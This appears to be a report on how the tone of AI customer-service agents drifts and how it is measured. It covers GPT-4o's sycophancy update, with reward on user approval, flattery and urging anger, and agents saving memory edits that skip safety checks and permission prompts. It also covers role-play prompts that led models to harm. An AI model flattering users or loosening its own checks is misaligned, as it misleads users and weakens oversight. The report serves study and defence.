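### The update that flattered people

A word count could find the goblin quirk. OpenAI had a more serious problem in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models at the time, made it sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please the user. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, called the update "overly flattering or agreeable". Its later *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a fuller explanation and is unusually frank about how the update passed OpenAI's tests.

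OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. It watched early use and feedback for two days, and by Sunday it was clear the model was not behaving as intended. Staff changed the model's instructions late that night to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Before the release, the update had done well on most of the evidence OpenAI normally used:

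- **Offline evaluations**, which run the model on prepared test sets, generally looked good. That included the ones that tested behaviour.
- **A/B tests**, which gave the new version to a small number of users, suggested that people liked it. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use in these tests.
- **Expert testers**, who talk to each new model before launch, were less comfortable. Some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about the change in its tone and style. But their testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy.

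OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the tests required for release measured it. The company put the users' approval ahead of the testers' unease and later described this as "the wrong call".

The users' approval was weaker evidence than it seemed, because the update had added a training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI used the same kind of rating to judge the result. A model trained to earn approval will tend to get good ratings whether or not it has become more useful. OpenAI's early assessment was that this reward and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward that limited flattery. It did not say how much each change had contributed.

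The drift was towards warmth, so a hostility detector would have missed it, and a sentiment score might have improved. Excessive agreement can still do harm. OpenAI found that the updated model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. A customer-service agent with the same fault might send someone whose parcel is late a friendly message that few operators would want sent, such as "You're completely right, they've treated you disgracefully. I'd cancel everything today."

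An operator therefore needs to watch for changes in both directions. An LLM judge's rubric can include checks for unwarranted praise, claims of personal closeness and agreement with false statements. Fixed test questions can work well for checking false agreement. For example, if a test customer wrongly insists that the company gives refunds after two years, the agent should politely correct the customer.

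OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat personality problems as a reason to block a launch, even when the only evidence was testers' judgement. It also planned to let volunteers test models early and said it would announce even subtle updates. These were plans, however, and the goblin habit still got through about six months later. A stray goblin is much less serious than encouraging someone's anger, but both problems began with a reward that reinforced more than OpenAI intended.

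### Drift within sessions with a care assistant

OpenAI's two cases concern changes between versions. Measuring drift within a conversation requires labeling each reply and recording its position. *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (Viranda, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to ARC, a voice assistant that takes older adults through health check-ins and activities such as planning exercise. In the study, eighty paid volunteers aged 65 to 80 talked to ARC on a tablet over three days. The conversations were real, but ARC was not a commercial service.

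The researchers counted a reply as drift if it departed from the session's goal or protocol. Their main categories were:

- **content drift**, such as material unrelated to the session's goal;
- **functional drift**, an action that the session did not allow, such as giving advice during a check-in meant only for assessment;
- **process drift**, such as asking several unrelated questions at once or ending too early;
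- **boundary drift**, which breaks the limits set for the assistant;
- **misgrounded replies**, which lack a proper basis in the available information.

These categories concern the assistant's role and task more than rudeness. A kind suggestion about exercise could count as drift if it came during a check-in, and a curt reply could pass if it followed the protocol. The nearest equivalent in customer service is an agent that oversteps its role, as Woolworths' Olive did when it talked about its mother.

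Three people labelled 60 sessions, discussed their disagreements and refined the definitions. One of them, the first author, then settled the final labels. A language model, GPT-5.4-mini, labelled the remaining sessions using the finished definitions, the protocol for each type of session and four worked examples.

The model labelled 455 of the assistant's 4,338 turns (10.5%) as drift across the 449 sessions analysed. Nearly two-thirds of the sessions had no drift. Physical Wellness sessions accounted for 17% of the turns but 40% of the drift. In those sessions, 24.4% of turns were drift, compared with 2.0% in sessions where people reminisced.

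Viranda and colleagues also divided each session into ten equal parts. In Physical Wellness sessions, drift rose from 3% of turns in the first tenth to a peak of 38% (95% confidence interval, 25% to 50%) between 60% and 70% of the way through. These sessions averaged about ten assistant turns, so the peak came at roughly the seventh turn.

Conversation length alone doesn't explain the peak well, since the rate fell again afterward. The task may matter more. Physical Wellness sessions move from goals to reflection and then to an action plan, and making a plan gives the assistant more chances to overstep. Boundary drift occurred in 49 of these sessions' 65 drift episodes, which fits this explanation, but the researchers did not test it. An operator that sees a similar peak should check what its agent is usually doing at that point before limiting conversation length.

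The participants' ratings did not reflect the problem. The second day, when they did the Physical Wellness session and one on memory skills, had the highest average usefulness rating of the three days, at 3.93 out of 5.

The drift figures are uncertain because the automatic labels were not very reliable. In a check of 12 sessions, human reviewers found 30 turns with drift. The model found 15 of them and raised no false alarms (100% precision, 50% recall), so the true rate of drift may be well above 10.5%. On a separate set of 36 sessions, agreement between the model and the human labels was weak, at 0.22 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The researchers treat all their drift results as exploratory. The peak could still be real if the model missed a similar share of drift early and late in the sessions, but 30 turns are too few to check that.

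### What studies of real contact centres report

The closest evidence from a working contact centre comes from Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment from August 2024 in which Alibaba randomly assigned 647 workers to two groups. One group supervised an AI agent on standard requests and handled other chats themselves, while the other group worked without the agent. Software monitored the AI's chats for signs of customer frustration and for requests beyond the agent's abilities, and passed those chats to the supervising worker.

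In 3,874 chats, the software raised no alert and no worker stepped in. Customers rated these chats 0.858 points lower on a five-point scale than similar chats handled by people, but they were no more likely to contact the company again about the same problem within seven days. Wang and colleagues conclude that the lower ratings probably reflected how the AI communicated, not whether it solved the problem.

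If they are right, the monitoring software missed a widespread style problem. That is plausible, because a customer can find an agent cold without becoming frustrated enough to trigger an alert. But the study did not score the AI's tone, and customers may have disliked dealing with software regardless of its tone. Only about 16% of the chats in this comparison were rated.

Wang and colleagues used a language model to score how empathetic human workers were after taking over from the AI. A score of 1 meant a mechanical reply, 2 a standard expression of sympathy and 3 a response suited to the customer's situation. They had to tell the model that a standard apology was not enough for a high score. On 500 chats, its scores matched the human labels 94.99% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.88.

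That is strong agreement, but it doesn't show what kind of mistakes the scorer made. The study reports no precision, recall or false positive rate for these scores, and no accuracy figures for the software that raised the live alerts. Percentage agreement can also be misleadingly high when a fault is rare. If 10 of 500 replies were rude, a scorer that called every reply polite would agree with the human labels 98% of the time. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, so that scorer's kappa would be zero, but a kappa of 0.88 still doesn't show how many errors were missed cases and how many were false alarms.

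*Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* tested 18 language models on 3,000 real transcripts of human agents. The models answered questions such as whether the agent had greeted the customer. Their accuracy averaged about 82% and ranged from 66% to 94%. The researchers then changed details that should not have affected the answers, such as the agent's name, past scores or number of polite phrases. Depending on the model, between 5.4% and 13.0% of the yes-or-no verdicts flipped. A change in wording that made no difference to the service could therefore change the quality scores of an operator using such a model.

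The telecom and retail calls that Singh and colleagues scored came from a benchmark, so they don't provide the missing evidence from live traffic. The results do suggest caution about automatic scores, since the two LLM judges rated the user's experience about twice as high as the human evaluator did.

None of these studies gives error rates for detecting rudeness by an AI agent in live customer service.

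## Experiments: what makes an agent's tone drift

Logs alone rarely show what changed an agent's tone, because angry customers may also make harder requests and have longer conversations. Few researchers have run experiments on customer-service agents to separate these causes. Most of the evidence comes from general-purpose models that were arguing, solving puzzles or discussing someone's feelings.

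### ChatGPT in five parking disputes

*Can ChatGPT reciprocate impoliteness?*, by the Lancaster University linguists Vittorio Tantucci and Jonathan Culpeper, tests whether ChatGPT returns rudeness. They took five real arguments over parking from YouTube videos. At each turn, they gave ChatGPT 4.0 the real dialogue so far and asked for "the most plausible response" by one speaker to another. They then compared ChatGPT's line with the real one. They never added ChatGPT's lines to the dialogue, so nobody in the argument responded to them.

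They scored every turn with a formula:

impoliteness = (2 × impolite constructions) + impolite words + personal address + scaled length

An impolite construction is a stock pattern, such as a threat or "you are an [insult]". Personal address adds 1 when the speaker aims the remark at "you". Scaled length is the number of standard deviations by which the turn's word count is above or below the average.

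In one dispute, a man was filming a driver who was going the wrong way. He called her "love", pointed out the right way and added, "you touch me in that I'll get you arrested". The threat is one impolite construction, worth 2 points. The turn has no impolite words, "you" adds 1, and its 20 words add 1.9:

(2 × 1) + 0 + 1 + 1.9 = 4.9

The mocking "love" adds nothing to the score because the formula counts only conventional rudeness. Tantucci and Culpeper recorded implied impoliteness separately. The formula also counts length as effort put into being rude, so it would make a poor tone monitor. A courteous 24-word explanation would score 2.6, higher than the 1.7 for "Idiot!"

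ChatGPT was less impolite than the people overall. Human turns scored 0.53 points higher for impoliteness on average (95% credible interval, 0.08 to 0.97), and people used more taboo words. ChatGPT relied more on implied impoliteness, which appeared in 27% of its turns and 9% of the human ones. In one real exchange, a man answered a driver with a string of obscenities. ChatGPT's version of his reply ended "it's called being considerate".

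ChatGPT's score also rose by 0.08 points per turn, or roughly one point over 15 turns. In one dispute it threatened to scratch a car with a key. The size of the rise is uncertain. A table in the appendix gives an interval of 0.01 to 0.14 points per turn, so the rise over 15 turns could be as small as 0.15 points or as large as 2.1. The main text of the accepted manuscript gives the interval as 0.1 to 0.14, which must be a misprint because it doesn't contain 0.08.

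### Writing lines for an angry driver

The experiment doesn't support the claim in Lancaster University's press release for the study, *AI can give as good as it gets ... or better*, that AI systems "can learn to seek revenge". ChatGPT was predicting what one angry stranger would say to another, and nobody had insulted ChatGPT itself. A calm, helpful line would often have been a bad prediction.

ChatGPT's explanations of its replies fit this reading. The researchers asked for one after each turn, and they resemble a scriptwriter's notes. One describes the "projected reply" of a speaker called C, and another explains that "C3 mocks A with sarcasm". ChatGPT also sometimes stopped to ask whether the material was for an academic project and not meant to cause harm.

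Tantucci and Culpeper disagree, writing that they asked ChatGPT only to respond to each turn, not to reproduce human conversations. They think the memory of a heated exchange can override the model's training to be polite. But their prompt asked for a response by a particular person, and the rise in rudeness has a simpler explanation. The real arguments became more heated as they went on, and each request contained all of that dialogue, so good predictions of the replies would have become ruder too.

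The model's predictions weren't always accurate. When a second driver joined one dispute, she actually said "Excuse me" and then "Could you move please?", but the line ChatGPT generated for her began "Jesus, get a grip". The model may have predicted rudeness from everyone in a car-park argument.

Quan and Chen (2025), a study the paper cites, comes closer to a customer's experience because the impolite messages were addressed to ChatGPT itself. ChatGPT 4.0 engaged less with these messages than with polite ones, but its replies were not clearly impolite. An agent that did this would give angry customers colder service without writing anything a moderation classifier would flag.

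The parking experiment shows that ChatGPT 4.0 would write threats and sarcasm when asked for a character's words. This matters to operators because the DPD customer got the company's chatbot to insult DPD simply by asking. The experiment is much weaker evidence of how an agent speaks for itself, and the model is old, since ChatGPT had already reached version 5 when Tantucci and Culpeper wrote the paper.

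### Agents facing hostile or dissatisfied people

In *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied people who were hostile to the chatbot itself. They invited Reddit users whose comments had been removed by moderators and scored as toxic by Perspective API to talk to a chatbot about their behaviour online. The chatbots, which ran on GPT-3.5 and later GPT-4, held 553 conversations with people recruited between August 2023 and April 2024.

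In 21% of the conversations, the user trolled the chatbot or was hostile to it, for example by swearing. The researchers read 150 conversations closely and found that the chatbots never responded with anger or frustration. This is better evidence about agents than the parking disputes, because the chatbots were speaking for themselves to real people, who were unpaid volunteers.

The study can't rule out a slow decline, however. Half the conversations had three or fewer messages from each side, and at the rate Tantucci and Culpeper measured, three turns would add only about a quarter of a point. The researchers also judged how calm the chatbots stayed by reading the conversations, without scoring each reply.

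Several users still found the calm chatbots condescending, and one asked, "The actual purpose of this bot is to piss me off, right?" For a second round, the researchers made the chatbots more casual and had them dwell less on the removed comment. The share of hostile conversations fell from 29% to 11%, though the new tone may not account for the whole drop, because the invitation and opening message also changed. Operators should still consider whether their agent is provoking some of the anger it receives.

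Repeated rejection can change a model's tone even when the user stays civil. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave models number puzzles with no solution and rejected each answer with a neutral message such as "No, that's not right. Try again." An LLM judge scored the frustration in each reply from 0 to 10. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, the average rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth, and more than 70% of its eight-turn conversations reached 5 or higher. Google's Gemini models also scored high, but the rate was below 1% for the other families, which included Claude, GPT, Grok and Qwen.

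Gemma's outbursts sounded more despairing than hostile. One high-scoring reply began "I give up. Seriously." and continued in broken sentences and capital letters. The two people Tencent's Yuanbao insulted had also asked for repeated revisions, so this experiment makes repeated rejection a more plausible trigger for those insults. But it doesn't show that rejection produces insults, and Yuanbao is a different product.

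When the researchers used ordinary requests from real chats instead of puzzles, no model scored 5 or higher until the third turn, so a release test made up of single questions would have found no such scores.

No published study appears to have repeated the parking experiment with a current model in a customer-service role. The closest is *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (Ng, Hong and colleagues, 2026), which presents a benchmark of 2,500 complaint scenarios built from real exchanges on X between customers and companies such as airlines, hotels and shops. One language model played the customer, revealing the details gradually, and another played the agent.

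Highly aggressive customers tended to make the agents concede too much. Some agents may also have been curt, but the benchmark doesn't score rudeness. Its closest measure is "interactional justice", which rates how well the agent treated the customer personally on a scale from 1 to 5. GPT-5 averaged between 3.1 and 3.5 across the five industries, and the smaller GPT-4o mini between about 2.2 and 2.4. GPT-5 was also the main judge, though the researchers compared its ratings with those from people and other models.

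Ng and colleagues also found that agents responded with more empathy when given the customer's whole story at the start. Some apparent coldness may therefore come from an agent answering before it has the full story. An operator could reduce this by having the agent ask more questions or by giving it the order history.

Agents may increasingly deal with other agents. *MoltNet* (2026) examined Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found much less anger there than among people on Reddit. But conflict in a post tended to carry over into the comments, though a contentious subject could explain some of this by inviting conflict in both.

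### Reading drift inside a model

All of these studies judge the words a model produced. Researchers with access to a model's activations can also measure drift before it is obvious in the text. To build a direction for courtesy, they can subtract one set of average activations from another, as Lu and colleagues did for a model's default character:

*v* = average for courteous replies − average for rude replies

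They then average the activations over each new reply, *a*, and calculate its position along that direction, called its projection:

projection = (*a* · *v*) ÷ length of *v*

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding the results. Real models have thousands of activations at each layer, but an invented example with two shows the calculation. If the courteous average is (4, 3) and the rude average is (1, −1), then *v* is (3, 4) and its length is 5.

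| Reply (invented) | Activations | Projection |
|---|---|---|
| Courteous average | (4, 3) | (3×4 + 4×3) ÷ 5 = 4.8 |
| Rude average | (1, −1) | (3×1 − 4×1) ÷ 5 = −0.2 |
| Agent's first reply | (4, 2.5) | (3×4 + 4×2.5) ÷ 5 = 4.4 |
| Agent's eighth reply | (2, 1) | (3×2 + 4×1) ÷ 5 = 2.0 |

The eighth reply has moved 2.8 of the 5 points from the courteous average to the rude one, or 56% of the way, and it may not yet contain a rude word. The method detects only changes along the chosen direction. A reply with activations of (8, 0) would also have a projection of 4.8, although it is far from the courteous average.

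In Anthropic's 2025 work on "persona vectors", Chen and colleagues found such directions for individual character traits. According to Lu and colleagues, the work also showed that training can push a model's character along these directions, often in unexpected ways. A company that trains its own agent could therefore compare projections before and after training.

Lu and colleagues used their own direction, which they call the Assistant Axis, to study 100 conversations on each of four subjects. Each conversation ran up to 15 turns, and other AI models played the users. The three models they tested stayed close to their usual character when helping with coding and writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI.

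Customer service wasn't one of the topics tested, and the models had no operator's instructions to follow. A request to change a delivery date resembles the practical tasks that kept the models steady, but the same agent could also hear from a customer closing a dead parent's account, who may say things closer to the emotional disclosures that made them drift.

Lu and colleagues also tested whether a user's latest message predicted the model's position on the axis. The message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous reply. They conclude that the latest message matters more than the model's previous position.

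This makes the word "drift" a little misleading. A model may seem to drift steadily when it is mostly responding to increasingly unusual messages. That fits Microsoft's remark that Bing chat reflected users' tone better than it fits the idea that long conversations make a model less polite. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a user's latest message depends on everything said earlier and nobody scored these replies for rudeness. Some older evidence suggests that models can change without any human pressure. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Li and colleagues in which LLaMA-2-70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself.

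Distance from the default character is also an imperfect warning of bad behaviour. Lu and colleagues asked Qwen 3 32B and the other models to play a role, then made a harmful request on the next turn. The further the first reply was from the default, the more often the model complied, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. But the "angel" and "demon" roles were about equally far from the default, and models complied more often when playing the demon. An operator that used this axis would still need someone to read the flagged replies.

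### Holding a model's tone steady

Activations can also be used to correct a model while it writes. Lu and colleagues call their method activation capping. It sets a minimum projection, τ, and adjusts the activations, *h*, whenever they fall below it:

*h* ← *h* − *v* × min(*h* · *v* − τ, 0)

Here *v* is the Assistant Axis, scaled to a length of 1. If the projection is below the minimum, τ, the formula adds just enough of *v* to raise it to τ. Otherwise, the last term is zero and the activations stay the same. In the invented example, *v* is (0.6, 0.8) and the eighth reply has a projection of 2. With a minimum of 3, capping would change the reply's activations from (2, 1) to (2.6, 1.8), which have a projection of 3.

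The researchers had to cap several layers at once, 8 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. They tested the method on prompts that assign a model a character to get it to do harm. Capping cut harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering performance on tests of knowledge, maths, instruction-following and emotional intelligence. Without capping, these prompts succeeded 65% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, so a 60% cut would still leave a success rate of roughly 26% to 35%.

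Nobody has shown that capping prevents rudeness in customer service. Capping also pulls a model towards the character its developer gave it, which may differ from the one the operator wants. A games shop's jokey agent might fall below the minimum even when behaving as intended.

An operator that runs its own model can instead train it on pairs of replies in which one is marked as better. Soligo and colleagues did this with 280 pairs of calm and frustrated answers to number puzzles. The share of Gemma's replies with high frustration scores fell from 35% to 0.3%, and the improvement held for other questions and for hostile users. Ng and colleagues combined this kind of training with selected examples of good complaint handling. The small model Qwen3-8B's score for its treatment of customers rose from 2.85 to 3.69, above GPT-5's 3.11 on the same test.

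### Changes that an agent saves

Some agents save notes about a user and load them in later conversations, so their behaviour can change over several weeks even if the model and the operator's instructions stay the same. *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested this with OpenClaw, software for personal AI agents that keeps such notes in text files. The study did not measure tone, and "toxic" in its title refers to harmful notes.

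They simulated 24-turn chats in which a user made everyday requests and nobody tried to attack the agent. They then looked for edits to its files that would make it ask permission less often, use tools more freely or skip safety checks. Each edited file received a severity from 0 to 3 for each of these three changes. The researchers averaged the severities and multiplied the result by a weight from 1 to 3, depending on how much the file influences the agent. An edit to the main memory file, which has a weight of 3, with severities of 2, 1 and 0 would add:

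3 × (2 + 1 + 0) ÷ 3 = 3

After routine chats, the average total score ranged from 3.90 for Grok 4.20 to 6.66 for MiniMax M2.7, with GPT-5.4 at 5.47. Hiding a malicious instruction in the chat sometimes made little difference. For Kimi K2.5, the worst kind raised the score only from 4.52 to 4.64. Chats based on 50 real conversations scored lower than the fully artificial ones but still produced risky edits. The scores cover what the agents saved, not how often later behaviour would have gone wrong, because the researchers reset the files after each chat.

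Tone could change by the same route, because OpenClaw also has files for the agent's style and the user's profile. If a customer jokes about a late pizza and the agent notes "prefers banter", it might then be flippant when the same customer reports food poisoning. Fixed test questions from a new account would miss this, so an operator whose agent has a memory should also test with accounts that have long histories and log every change to the saved notes.

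Xu and colleagues built a filter, StateGuard, in which language models review each edit and undo the risky ones. Its most effective version lowered the average scores to between 0.03 and 0.14, but wrongly flagged 49% to 61% of harmless edits, depending on the model. The researchers suggest asking the user to confirm doubtful edits instead of undoing them. A customer who only wants a refund may not welcome the extra question, so an operator might prefer to have staff review those edits.

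### Options for an operator that rents its model

An operator without access to a model's activations can still run experiments on its text. It makes sense to start with the rejection test before choosing a model, because Gemma differed so much from most other families that the choice of model may matter more than any later adjustment. The test needs at least eight turns and should use the company's real tasks, such as handling a customer who keeps rejecting the refund options.

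The operator can also separate the effects of hostility and length by writing four versions of the same complaint. The facts and the request stay the same, while the customer is polite or hostile and the conversation is short or long. Each version needs many runs, since the agent's answers will vary. The results might look like this:

| Curt replies at the end (invented) | Short conversation | Long conversation |
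|---|---|---|
| Polite customer | 1% | 2% |
| Hostile customer | 4% | 11% |

Here hostility raises the rate in both short and long conversations, while length raises it mainly when the customer is hostile. Limiting conversation length would help, but it would lower the rate for polite customers by only one percentage point. Telling the agent how to respond to insults would be a better first step.

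The customer's lines can come from a fixed script or from another model. A script keeps every run comparable, but its next line may not make sense after an unexpected reply. A model can adapt to the agent's replies, but its lines may become angrier because the agent was rude, which makes cause and effect harder to separate. Running the experiment both ways would show whether the choice affects the result.

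Another approach is to ask the agent the same question at different points in a conversation. *SPASM* (2026), which describes a system for generating dialogues between AI characters, uses this to measure drift from text alone. Software turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then calculates how far each later answer is from the first:

drift at turn *t* = 1 − cosine of the angle between the first answer's embedding and the one at turn *t*

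The drift is 0 when two embeddings point in the same direction. If the first embedding were (1, 0) and a later one (0.8, 0.6), the drift would be 0.2. An operator could ask its agent, "How would you tell a customer that a refund isn't possible?" The operator should ask this in a copy of the conversation, so the customer never sees the question and it doesn't affect the agent's next reply.

A large distance shows that the answer changed, but the later answer could be ruder or could just mention the customer's parcel. The operator could instead build a direction from embeddings of its own courteous and rude messages, then project each reply onto it, as researchers do with activations. This would measure only the text, so it would depend on whether the embedding software can detect sarcasm.

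*ContextEcho* (2026), a benchmark of long coding sessions, adds a test that doesn't need an LLM judge, so an update to the judge can't cause a false alarm. The model must output one command with no introduction or formatting, and simple software checks whether it did. A customer-service version could be "Reply with the order number only." Failure could show that the agent was following its instructions less closely, though it wouldn't prove that the agent had become rude.

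Operators of customer-service agents can use the finding that a user's latest message predicts a model's position. They can group customers' messages by meaning and check which groups precede badly rated replies. They can then send more conversations containing those kinds of messages to reviewers, or give the agent specific instructions for handling them.

Instructions help, but longer ones aren't always better. When Ng and colleagues gave agents a written procedure for handling complaints, GPT-5's score for how it treated customers rose from 3.17 to 3.86, and Llama 3.3 70B's rose from 2.20 to 2.71. Adding example cases to the procedure removed most of the gain, lowering the scores to 3.28 and 2.26. The researchers suspect that the models struggled to reconcile the examples with the general rules.

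Soligo and colleagues found that reassuring messages asking Gemma to stay calm cut its average frustration score from 4.3 to 2, but 10.5% of its replies still scored 5 or higher.

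## How accurately software judges tone

Many of the figures in the last two sections came from software, often an LLM judge, so they are only as reliable as its judgments. Few published tests compare software's judgments of customer-service agents' tone with human labels. The closest tests use simulated complaints, supportive conversations between people, and messages between AI agents playing a game.

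### Word lists

A lexicon can be a plain list of insults, but many lists give each word a weight and add up the weights in a message. Suppose a list contains "sorry" (−1), "can't" (−1), "nuisance" (−2), "wonderful" (+3), "thank you" (+2) and "great" (+3). Two messages from the invented parcel complaint would score as follows:

| Message (invented) | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| I'm sorry, but I can't refund this without a photo. I know that's a nuisance. | −1 − 1 − 2 | −4 |
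| Wonderful, a photo of your thumb. Thank you so much, that's a great help. | 3 + 2 + 3 | +8 |

The considerate refusal scores far worse than the sarcastic reply. Some word lists add rules, such as reversing a word's weight after "not", but that rule wouldn't help here because the sarcastic reply contains no "not".

A list of insults suits tone better. A list containing "idiot", "stupid" and "whining" would flag two of the complaint's ten messages. Both are rude, so precision is 100%, but the complaint contains four rude messages, so recall is only 50%. Adding the phrase "as I have now explained" would catch a third rude message and raise recall to 75%, but it might also flag a harmless message such as "As I have now explained your options, shall I book the repair?"

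Those figures apply to one list and one conversation. The next section gives the measured precision of a list meant to find hostile users.

### Trained classifiers

A classifier breaks a message into words and word fragments, converts them into numbers and combines those numbers using weights it learned from labelled examples. The result, *z*, can be any size, and a standard formula squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1:

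score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*z*))

A *z* of 0 gives a score of 0.5, a *z* of 2 gives about 0.88, and a *z* of −2 gives about 0.12. The open model toxic-bert calculates six such scores for each message, including one for threats and one for insults. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) tested this model for bias.

Toxic-bert and Perspective API both learned from online comments, and a classifier trained that way can do badly on other kinds of rudeness. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Gervais and colleagues that compared Perspective's scores with human labels for incivility in tweets by members of the US Congress. The best result at any cut-off was an F1 of 0.33. F1 combines precision and recall in one figure:

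F1 = (2 × precision × recall) ÷ (precision + recall)

A detector would score 0.33 if, for example, half the tweets it flagged were uncivil and it found a quarter of all the uncivil tweets. Politicians' tweets differ from service messages, but rudeness in both presumably involves little swearing. Perspective still outperformed academic models at finding hate speech in realistic tests, so the weakness wasn't unique to Google's tool.

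Perspective also scored only the first 501 characters of a text, or roughly 90 words, so a long reply that turned nasty in its last line could have passed. This limit was missing from the published documentation.

### Replacing Perspective API

At its peak, Perspective handled 500 million requests a day. As of early December 2026 it is still running, but it will shut down at the end of the month. Jigsaw stopped taking requests for higher usage limits in February and isn't directly helping users move to another service.

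Hartmann and colleagues reviewed the main alternatives and found problems with all of them:

- **Detoxify**, the most used open alternative, learned from Jigsaw's own competition data, so it has inherited Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. Its documentation warns that it scores profanity as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author".
- **OpenAI's moderation service** is free and has thirteen fixed categories. Users call it by a name ending in "latest", and the model behind that name may change.
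- **Llama Guard and ShieldGemma** are open models that read a written policy along with each message. An operator could include a rule against sarcasm and keep its own copy of the model, but the wording of the policy then becomes part of the detector and needs version numbers too.

Models that read a policy look most useful for monitoring tone, because the other models' fixed categories leave out most of what an operator means by tone. A model that reads a policy may still apply it incorrectly.

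A company that still uses Perspective should rescore its reference set before the service closes and keep the results. It can then choose the new detector's cut-off by comparing both detectors' scores with the human labels. It should not reuse Perspective's cut-off, because classifiers scale their scores differently. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 public datasets, so comparisons will remain possible after the shutdown.

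### Mentioned insults, dialect and other languages

Classifiers often confuse mentioning abuse with committing it. They may flag an agent that writes "I'm sorry our driver called you an idiot" because the message, though kind, contains an insult. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2024 finding that Perspective labelled counterspeech (replies that oppose abuse) as hateful. Virgin Money's chatbot made a cruder version of this error when it objected to the bank's own name.

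Naming a group of people can also change a sentence's score. Ghimire gave toxic-bert the sentence "That Christian guy is pointing a gun at that lady" and got a toxicity score of 0.68. Replacing "Christian" with "Muslim" raised the score to 0.90. A cut-off of 0.7 would have flagged only the second sentence. One pair isn't enough to estimate an error rate, but an operator can easily test hundreds by putting different nationalities, religions and product names into its agent's usual sentences.

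In 2019, Sap and colleagues found that widely used hate-speech datasets linked features of African American English with toxicity. Models trained on this data were up to twice as likely to label tweets in the dialect offensive as other tweets. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber found a similar bias that year in classifiers trained on each of five Twitter datasets, according to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026). The people who label the data may contribute to the bias. In a 2022 study, annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic.

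Later tests suggest the problem hasn't gone away. Ghimire ran toxic-bert on 10,000 tweets in African American English and 10,000 in Standard American English. The average toxicity score was 0.279 for the African American English tweets and 0.148 for the others. Dialect may not explain the whole gap, because the two sets differed in content and one may have contained more swearing. Ghimire's false positive rates are also rough, because nobody labelled the tweets by hand and he assumed that all of them were harmless.

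Language models have a related bias against African American English. According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), Hofmann and colleagues found that models such as GPT-4 described African Americans favourably when a prompt mentioned race, but made negative judgements when only the dialect implied it. Another study found that reward models, which score answers during training, were on average 4% less accurate on texts in African American English and often preferred texts that weren't written in it. An LLM judge could therefore mark down an agent that matches its customers' dialect, even if the agent is as courteous as before.

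Software makes a similar error with reclaimed terms, which are insults that the targeted group uses about itself. In a 2021 study of a toxicity-scoring service, the service rated many prominent American drag queens' Twitter accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists. A company's agent probably shouldn't use such words itself, but it could repeat them when confirming a customer's username or order.

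Software can score text in languages other than English too low or too high. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97, but rated German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. A company that used a single cut-off could miss insults sent to its Hindi-speaking customers, while its German reviewers wasted time on harmless messages. Each language therefore needs its own labelled sample and cut-off.

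### Missing context and polite refusals

Whether a reply is rude can depend on the message it answers. "Please don't use words like that" is reasonable after a slur but insulting after a question about savings accounts. A detector that scores only the agent's message, as Perspective does, gives it the same score in both cases. An operator can include the customer's previous message, as long as the detector can distinguish the customer's words from the agent's.

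Detectors that rely on word choice also tend to mark down polite refusals. An operator can measure this by collecting, for example, 200 refusals that people have judged polite. If the detector flags 30, its false positive rate on refusals is 15%, which would be a serious problem for an agent that often declines refunds. The operator should also write a curt version of each refusal. A useful detector will score the curt versions worse, while one that penalizes refusal itself will score both about the same.

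An LLM judge can answer separate questions about the agent's manner and the outcome. In the complaint benchmark by Ng and colleagues, GPT-5, judging its own responses, rated the remedies 18.9% higher on average than its treatment of the customer. This gap shows that the judge wasn't just giving one overall rating twice, but bad news could still have affected its rating of the agent's manner.

### Which attitudes an LLM judge recognises

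The evidence is mixed on whether an LLM judge is better than a classifier at detecting rudeness that depends on context, although being able to read the earlier messages should give it an advantage.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy*, used GPT-5.6 Luna to label how politely AI agents spoke to each other in Werewolf, a game of hidden roles. Their four categories come from a standard theory of politeness. In customer service, they might sound like this:

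| Strategy | Example (invented) |
|---|---|
| Blunt | Send another photo. |
| Friendly | Great start! Let's get one more photo and we'll sort this out. |
| Deferential | I'm sorry to trouble you, but could you possibly send another photo? |
| Indirect | It's a little hard to see the damage in this one. |

The judge matched the human label on 91% of 43 messages that two researchers had labelled the same way (95% confidence interval, 78% to 97%). It matched only 70% of the human labels on 135 pieces of feedback on other people's performances, such as recitals. It recognised all 31 blunt remarks but only 1 of the 14 indirect ones. With so few examples, the true share of indirect remarks it recognises could be as high as about 34%, which would still be poor.

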